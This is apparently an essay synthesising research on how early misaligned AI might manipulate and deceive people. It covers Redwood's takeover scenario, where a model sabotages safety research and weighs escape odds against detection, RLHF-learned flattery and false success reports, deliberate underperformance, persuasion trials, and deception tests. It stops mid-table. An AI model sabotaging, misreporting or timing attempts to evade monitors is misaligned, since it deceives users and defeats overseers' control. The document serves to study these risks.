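Redwood Research gives several reasons to think that an early misaligned system's aims would be unlikely to survive in its successors. Many different aims might lead to good performance in training, and if so, two misaligned models would be unlikely to end up with the same one. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between generations. A system that cares about its own continuation gains nothing from a successor that cares about the successor's continuation. An early system might try to pass on its aims by interfering with its successor's training, but its developer has already failed to give an AI the intended aims, and the system would have to attempt the same task in secret and with less feedback.

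The calculation changes if a failed attempt can go unnoticed, because the system can then fail and still wait for a better chance. The patient system has a 6% chance of success if it waits. If overseers miss half of all failed attempts, acting now gives it a total chance of 2% plus 0.98 × 0.5 × 6%, or about 4.9%, so it should still wait. If they miss four in five, the total is about 6.7%, so it should act now. Lax monitoring could therefore lead to earlier crude attempts and make it less likely that anyone learns from them.

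In Redwood's own fictional scenario, the misaligned system never makes the gamble. The system, a model called CoCo-Q, automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. It wants to take power but knows that it can't. Most of the time it does as people ask, but it subtly sabotages some safety research where the results are hard to check. It finds security holes in its datacentre and leaves them alone, because none offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of discovery. In December the company deploys CoCo-Q's successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and an AI takeover eventually follows. CoCo-Q's restraint is plausible, but it makes sense only if the system has something to lose by being found out. Either the chance to help a like-minded successor or its continuing sabotage would be enough. A system that expected its aims to vanish with it, and that had no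 small acts of sabotage worth protecting, would have less reason to hold back.

Developers could also offer the system a deal. Redwood proposes compensating an early misaligned AI, for example with a donation to a foundation that would further its interests, if it reveals its misalignment and stops sabotaging the developers' work. Suppose the compensation is worth a tenth as much to the system as complete success, and the system thinks there is an even chance that the developer will keep the promise. The offer is then worth 5% of complete success, which is more than the impatient system gets from either of its other options (2% and 1.5%) but less than the 6% the patient one gets by waiting. A deal of this size would therefore win over the systems most likely to make a crude attempt. It would also tell developers about the misalignment without anyone having to catch the system lying. Redwood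 says the main obstacle is that people may find it hard to make promises an AI would believe.

### Three sources of crudeness

An AI system's attempt at manipulation could be crude because the system lacks skill, judges the timing badly, or does not intend to hide. Any of these could explain a sentence in a log such as an agent's claim that the head of security had approved its access.

| Source | How the message came about | What would point to it |
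|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent meant to deceive the engineer and couldn't think of a claim that would stand up | It lies just as badly when researchers ask it to lie as well as it can |
| Bad judgement about timing | The agent can lie well, but overestimated its chances that day | It lies well on request, and its own estimates of success are far above its results |
| No intention to hide | The agent wrote what seemed likely to get the task done, without considering who might object | It behaves the same whether or not it believes anyone is watching, and leaves the evidence where it is |

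Researchers could first ask the agent to deceive someone in a simulation of the same situation. If it does this well, it doesn't lack the skill, but a poor performance is weaker evidence that it does, because an agent hiding its abilities might fail on purpose. Researchers could then rerun the original situation many times while changing one thing, such as whether the agent believes the logs are switched on. An agent that intends to hide its deception should lie less, or more carefully, when it thinks someone is reading the logs. Researchers could also ask the agent afterwards what it did, since an agent that thinks it has nothing to hide will often tell them.

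Bad judgement is harder to distinguish from a calculated gamble, in which the agent knows it will probably fail but has no better option. In both cases the agent tries to hide and fails. Its chain of thought may show which it is, if it includes an estimate of the odds and there is reason to trust it. Otherwise, researchers could change what the agent believes about its future, for instance by letting it read that the company has postponed its replacement by two years. An agent that was gambling should then become more patient. An agent that had overestimated its chances has less reason to change its plans, although it might also wait if the gain from waiting were large enough.

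Outsiders can rarely do any of this with a single incident. They have a log and perhaps some reasoning text, while the developer can run the model again.

The cause of the crudeness also affects what to expect from the next model. Lack of skill should diminish as models improve. Bad timing may diminish more slowly, because a system gets little safe practice at judging when it could deceive its overseers. A system that is crude because it sees nothing to hide could stay crude even as it becomes more capable, until training punishes the misconduct that people can see.

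## Manipulation learned from human approval, without a plan

Training can also reward misconduct that people don't see, in which case there may be no clumsy first lie to catch. Trazzi and Armstrong describe a system that would manipulate people from the start of its training and get steadily better at it.

### The newsfeed

Their example is a company that chooses the news for billions of people and has been accused of slanting it. The company promises to show only unbiased stories, so it lets readers label each story as biased or unbiased and trains a system to choose stories that readers label unbiased. But readers have biases too, so a story that suits a reader's prejudices may get a better label than an accurate one. The training therefore rewards stories for seeming unbiased, even while the system is far too simple to understand what a lie is.

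The company then worries that the system is short-sighted, and rewards it for the labels it collects over a month. Now a story can pay off by changing how the reader labels later stories. Trazzi and Armstrong describe what follows in four steps:

1. By trial and error, the system finds that readers with certain beliefs are easy to satisfy with certain stories.
2. It finds that some stories strongly change what readers believe.
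3. It learns to use such stories to move particular types of reader towards the beliefs that make them easy to satisfy.
4. It extends this to everyone, with a general strategy that adapts to each reader.

For example, the system might learn to put a blatantly slanted story among twenty others, which would make the twenty look fair by comparison. A socialist and a conservative would need different slanted stories, but the trick is the same. With billions of readers, the system could come across it by accident.

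The system might even hide its abilities without meaning to. Suppose it also writes news summaries, and readers are angry to learn that no human wrote them. Summaries that sound mechanical don't make anyone angry, so the system learns to write worse than it can.

The early steps are more believable than the later ones. Any recommender system learns who likes what. But to learn that a story shown in the first week improved a reader's labels in the fourth, the training would have to separate that story's effect from everything else that happened to the reader in between. The last step also assumes that methods which work on the most pliable readers can be gradually adapted to the least pliable.

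### Why a small minority is enough

Suppose an honest chatbot gets an average rating of 0.50 from every user, where 1 is the best possible. A second version behaves identically, except that it manipulates the 2% of users who are susceptible, and they rate it 1.0. Its average rating is 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.51, so training favours the second version.

It doesn't have to identify these users very accurately. If manipulation earns 0.20 from everyone else, it gains 0.50 for each susceptible user it picks and loses 0.30 for each mistake. Manipulation then produces a net gain as long as more than 37.5% of the people it picks are susceptible. If a system picked all of the susceptible 2% and wrongly picked 2% of the others, about half of its picks would be susceptible. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would encounter about two susceptible users, with a 13% chance of encountering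 none.

Training can reward manipulation only if the model sometimes tries it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours higher rewards. They prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with this multiplier among the answers the model gave before this training.

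For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting the user earns 0. With *β* = 1, the share of answers that agree rises to about 40%, and with *β* = 2 to about 65%. This calculation doesn't assume that the model has any aim. A rare behaviour grows slowly at first, because the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its starting share. If one answer in a thousand agrees, one round with *β* = 1 raises the share only to about 0.27%. But if the developer repeats the process, starting each time from the latest model, about half of the answers agree after seven rounds.

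People's preference for agreement is fairly weak in real data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points for votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on raters from five countries. Much of the preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A language model did the grading, though it matched the majority of human graders on about 92% of 299 test items.

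How much raters favour flattery depends a lot on who they are and what they are asked. Even a weak preference can still have a strong effect, because harder training magnifies it in the calculation by Shapira and colleagues.

Sycophancy also has sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.6 points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

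### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the worked example. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, act as if it had never tried, or suggest the weather in New York made the trip a bad idea. In other tasks it learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to agree with extreme political opinions. The original model had done little of this except agree about politics, but harmful behaviour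 emerged within a few rounds.

The researchers then changed the therapy-like task so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it needed only some recognisable difference between the two groups. This is a very limited form of reading people, because the experimenters had built in the difference, and real people's weaknesses may be less obvious from what they type.

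Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

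When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes openly proposed manipulating the user for that purpose. They call this motivated reasoning, and caution that the text may not reflect how the model actually reaches its answers. A monitor that checked such reasoning for malicious intent would usually find stated concern for the user instead.

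The users in this study were all simulated, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since. The effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, because other models gave similar results, up to a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Experiments with up to ten turns did not make the behaviour significantly worse, apparently because the training became unstable. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the newsfeed model quite well, but provides almost no evidence about manipulation planned over a month.

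A commenter on the newsfeed post proposed exposing such a system by testing it in a world of toy humans. A system with no plan would not hold back in the test, as a schemer might, but the test would work only if the toy humans resembled the people the system had learned to manipulate. When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer could build better tests from its own training conversations, which outsiders usually don't have.

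### Models that convinced raters of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people as judges. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained both with rewards meant to approximate human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for being right and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

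| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The trained story model was better at inventing statistics and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' simple tests. A detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but was little better than guessing on these models. One possible reason is that these models didn't internally represent their answers as wrong.

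People often cited the study as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. When they re-ran the training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could only learn to make its answers sound right.

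They then repeated one of the three set-ups using a newer model, full stories and written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Carroll had also worked on the user-feedback experiment. He and his colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

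In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, Wen's team argue that common training software often cuts texts short and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The point about raters is fair. But a developer who wants correct answers is unlikely to withhold the story from the model on purpose, so the results are better evidence of what a faulty set-up can produce than of what usually happens.

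Judging by both papers, approval seems to teach a model to mislead mainly when misleading is rewarded more than honest work. The booking chatbot couldn't make the tool work, and the original story model usually couldn't know the answer. If the model can do the task and the reward favours doing it properly, training may make it more accurate instead. An early misaligned system would therefore be most likely to learn to mislead people on tasks that it can't do and that they can't check.

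### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

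OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the trial users were also more likely to return to the chatbot daily. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

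OpenAI first explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Judging by the newsfeed model, longer-term feedback may also be dangerous. If that feedback measures whether people come back, training could reward a chatbot for making itself hard to give up.

### Attachment and delusions

Going back to the previous version did not end the problem, because that version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this at the time. In March he and other leaders had already received odd emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

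Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and persuaded a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, took his own life in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents have sued OpenAI.

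These cases show that the harm can be severe, but not how common it is or how often the chatbot caused it. From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some of these people would have been ill or lonely anyway, and the sample doesn't measure the effects of earlier, more sycophantic models. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since perhaps 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers everyone who might be susceptible, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate of how many people showed signs.

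Research on attachment has a similar problem with cause and effect. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because unhappy people talk to chatbots more. There is stronger evidence that users do become attached. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and by mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again.

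### Whether this is manipulation, and whether anyone noticed

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". This counts as manipulation, which by definition doesn't require an intention. The false bookings also seem to count as deception. The chatbot makes the false claim because similar claims earned good ratings, and they earned good ratings because users believed them. Similarly, a fly orchid attracts male wasps by resembling a female, without having a plan. Even if deception requires an intention, the false claim still leaves the customer without a ticket.

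The evidence from products is less clear. Flattery that makes a bad business plan look good is manipulative in its effect. In the published accounts of users' delusions, though, the chatbot mostly seems to have followed and magnified ideas that users brought to it, rather than leading them towards a goal of its own.

Whether people noticed depended on how the harm was spread. The April update irritated so many users that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The March version did its worst damage to a small number of people, many of whom were delighted with it. OpenAI had the conversations, but its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. Even users who notice sycophancy don't always resist it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some who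 stopped chatting and kept the tool for practical tasks, but also quotes one who said, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

An early misaligned system might therefore already know how to please the engineer whose password it wants, because its training rewarded it for pleasing people like her. Training on ratings of short conversations would have given it much less practice at keeping up a false identity for weeks or choosing the right moment to act, and none at hiding from the people who read the logs. When Williams and colleagues confronted one of their trained models about treating some users differently, it either refused to continue or admitted to tailoring its answers.

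## How well AI persuades people in experiments

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so their experiment couldn't measure how well an AI can persuade real people. Persuasion trials can measure this, and researchers have run some very large ones since 2025.

In a typical trial, researchers ask people to rate how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then randomly assign them to groups. One group talks to an AI that argues for the statement. The control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large difference between their average ratings is probably an effect of the conversation.

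If average agreement ends up at 60 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. That could mean everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest didn't move. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 points means 10 more people in every 100 took it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of trials, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The average effect on opinions was 9.4 points. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.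 A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### AI against expert persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders conflicted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers some studies in which AI did at least as well as people and others in which it did worse, and finds that differences in context explain much of the disagreement. The human persuaders in such studies often had no special skill and little reason to try hard.

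Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised and retitled version of the paper on expert persuaders mentioned earlier. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The other opponents were professional canvassers and the most persuasive members of the public, found through a three-week tournament. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

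| Persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
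| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 points |

The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

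The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With those limits, the AI was therefore about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it beat them only when it could say far more in the same time. This is superhuman persuasion of a sort, but it is quite different from the irresistible speech that sceptics have in mind.

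### What makes the AI persuasive

The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why claims matter. Each claim may persuade people a little, a long list may be more likely to include the one a listener cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

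The 2025 trials had similar results. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some subtler methods did worse than the simple instruction, including deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation.

Post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in pre-training adds about 1.6 points (Bocconi University's account gives a figure of under one point). But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training. The more persuasive version dates from 27 March 2025, so it seems to be the sycophantic one that some users had developed delusions while using. OpenAI was presumably not trying to make it better at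 political argument, so a system could become more persuasive as a side effect of training for something else.

Deliberate training can also make a small, freely available model more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the big companies' models. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference to their persuasiveness.

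Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but for the March version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often and was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because the models made so many claims that they ran out of good ones.

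Personalisation, which many people fear most, had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave models each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Akbulut and colleagues mention other research in which messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, so the question is still open. An agent could also learn much more about an engineer from months of their messages than from a short questionnaire. These trials barely test one of the five abilities, reading a particular person.

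### From opinions to actions

A misaligned agent that wants a password needs an engineer to hand it over, and may not care what the engineer believes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

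The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. An instruction that combined all the strategies got the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two kinds of effect, but they could easily have missed one with only eight strategies to compare. They measured a correlation of 0.18, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

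Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signatures rose mainly among people who did. The engineer with the password resembles the second group. She already wants the agent's work to go well, so the agent doesn't have to change her mind, only persuade her to take a particular action.

AI also did better than professionals at raising money. In the last of the expert trials, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

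Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children did not give detectably more of a new £1 bonus than the control group. Fading would hardly matter if an AI were manipulating someone into handing over a password, which takes a few seconds. It would matter more if the AI had to keep its developer's leaders believing that it is safe, unless repeated conversations can renew the effect, which these trials did not test.

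The DeepMind experiment found weaker effects on behaviour. On each of three topics, Akbulut and colleagues asked people for one commitment in principle and one that would cost them money. The AI did significantly better than information cards on only two of these six measures: agreeing to sign a petition on a policy, and staking a bonus on an investment plan. It didn't get significantly more people to donate to a policy group, and had no significant effect on either health commitment.

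Telling the AI to use manipulative tactics made no significant difference in the policy conversations, but it did in the other two subjects. It made people more likely to strengthen the view they already leaned towards in the finance exercise, and more likely to reverse their view in the health exercise. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it's unclear whether the tactics caused these effects.

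Some tactics may also work better than others. Disparaging an out-group and making people distrust their surroundings were associated with more change of belief, but the appeals to fear and guilt mentioned earlier were not. Those appeals may still be effective, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

### When the AI argues for something false

A misaligned system may use the same skills as an honest fundraiser, but it will often need people to believe things that are false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this kind of persuasion with a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of the 888 people who took it, a fifth worked alone. The others chatted with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the persuader tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong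 answer on others, chosen at random. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money when people followed their advice.

| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% |
| A human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

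When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time. This overstates Claude's influence, since people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders did (7.8 points). A later experiment found that another model, DeepSeek v3, was also better than the humans at persuading people to choose wrong answers, although it was not significantly more persuasive overall.

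AI can encourage false beliefs just as easily as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version did about as well in both directions. People rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it.

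Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracies by about two thirds and hardly affected its success at debunking them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These results are reassuring about people misusing AI, but less reassuring about misalignment, where the worry is that the system doesn't share its developer's goal of accuracy.

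The closest test of a hidden aim was a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. A search engine that listed these books near the top got 22.4% of people to pick one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. AI assistants instructed to promote them got 61.2% to do so. Only 22.3% of those people reported noticing any bias.

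In another version, the assistants had instructions to conceal what they were doing. The share of people who noticed any bias fell to 14.6%, but the share who picked a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. Concealment halved the effect over the 20% baseline, from about 41 percentage points to 21. It also roughly halved the researchers' score for how well people identified the promoted books, from 17.9% to 9.5%.

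The earlier formula, *s*/(*s* + *d*), gives a system that approaches one person after another until it either succeeds or gives itself away about a 70% chance of succeeding first without concealment and 69% with it. This is only a rough illustration, because one person can both pick the book and notice the promotion, and most people who notice something odd don't report it. But it suggests that concealment also makes the system less persuasive, and that simply telling a system to be subtle may gain it very little. A system that had practised could presumably do better.

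### Whether people resist being deceived

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we think. People who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so evolution should have favoured those who compared claims with what they already knew and considered who was making them. Costello and colleagues describe a similar view, that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and this may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. If this is right, an AI that argued for falsehoods should be at a disadvantage, because there is usually better evidence for the truth.

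The quiz results fit the idea that people keep track of who has misled them, though Liu and colleagues present them as exploratory. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, and the decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who saw through one of Claude's false arguments followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% before. Seeing through a human's false argument made no such difference.

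False beliefs were also easy to correct in the conspiracy experiments. In the version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points after a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first, and it ended lower than it had started. The correction depended on somebody knowing that the claims were false and telling the person. Most of the book buyers who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still did after learning which books were sponsored.

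People did much worse when they had to spot falsehoods unaided. In the expert trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This could be consistent with Mercier, because if people judge a claim by what they already know, they have little to judge it by when they have never thought about the subject.

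One possible reply to Mercier is that AI changes behaviour as well as survey answers. The donations and petitions show that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, but they don't show that people are easy to deceive. Save the Children is a real charity, and someone who gives it an extra 21 pence after hearing what the money can do may be acting sensibly. The quiz is better evidence that people are easy to deceive, because participants lost money by believing Claude. The book experiment also involved a hidden aim and a real choice, but fewer than 40% of participants valued their book above $1, so most had little reason to be careful.

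Mercier's argument therefore applies best to a system that repeatedly lies to the same person about things she can check, since it would probably lose her trust quickly. The argument applies much less to a system that gives her good advice for months and then lies once about something she can't check, because her vigilance about its earlier advice would have given her reason to trust it.

### From paid volunteers to an engineer

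All the participants in these trials had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be willing to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments outside a survey. That would seriously hinder a propagandist, but only slightly hinder an AI agent working for an engineer who already reads what it writes.

Most participants also had little direct knowledge they could use to check the AI's claims. In the expert trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But knowing more about a national policy doesn't help someone check unfamiliar statistics. An engineer who is told that the head of security has approved a request, however, can check by asking him.

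The stakes in the trials were also low, usually a pound or a dollar. People take more care over decisions that could lose them their jobs, if they recognise the risk. But a patient system would try to make its request look routine, and the trials give some idea of how people behave when a choice seems unimportant.

A general warning doesn't seem to offer much protection. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might not be helpful. In one version of the book experiment, researchers warned people that the assistant would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored", yet 55.5% still chose one of them. These people knew that the assistant might be biased, but they had no particular reason to think that following its advice would harm them.

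The methods that worked best in these trials could also make an AI's manipulation easier to detect. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions from 2025, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. An auditor with a search engine would catch at least some of them, even if the listener missed them all.

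The trials mostly measure how well AI argues in a single conversation, and it is now clearly very good at that. No trial had an AI pose as an invented colleague for several weeks. The experimenters also chose the aim, the target and the moment, so the AI never had to judge when to try.

The AI also talked to participants without anyone else interrupting, and any corrections came only after the conversation ended. An experiment closer to the engineer's situation would let participants consult a colleague before they acted, and would pay that colleague to catch the AI lying.

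## How well AI deceives in tests

Tests of deception fill some of the gaps in the persuasion trials, because somebody is usually trying to catch the AI and, in many of the tests, the AI decides for itself whether to lie. Researchers mainly use three kinds of test, and the agent that wants the engineer's password would be tested quite differently in each.

| Kind of test | What the agent would face | What the test mainly measures |
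|---|---|---|
| A scenario in which lying would help | It learns that the engineer gives access only to agents that passed a security check, which it failed. Nobody tells it to lie | Propensity |
| A test of one skill needed for hiding | Researchers tell it to get the password without raising suspicion, and score the attempt | Capability |
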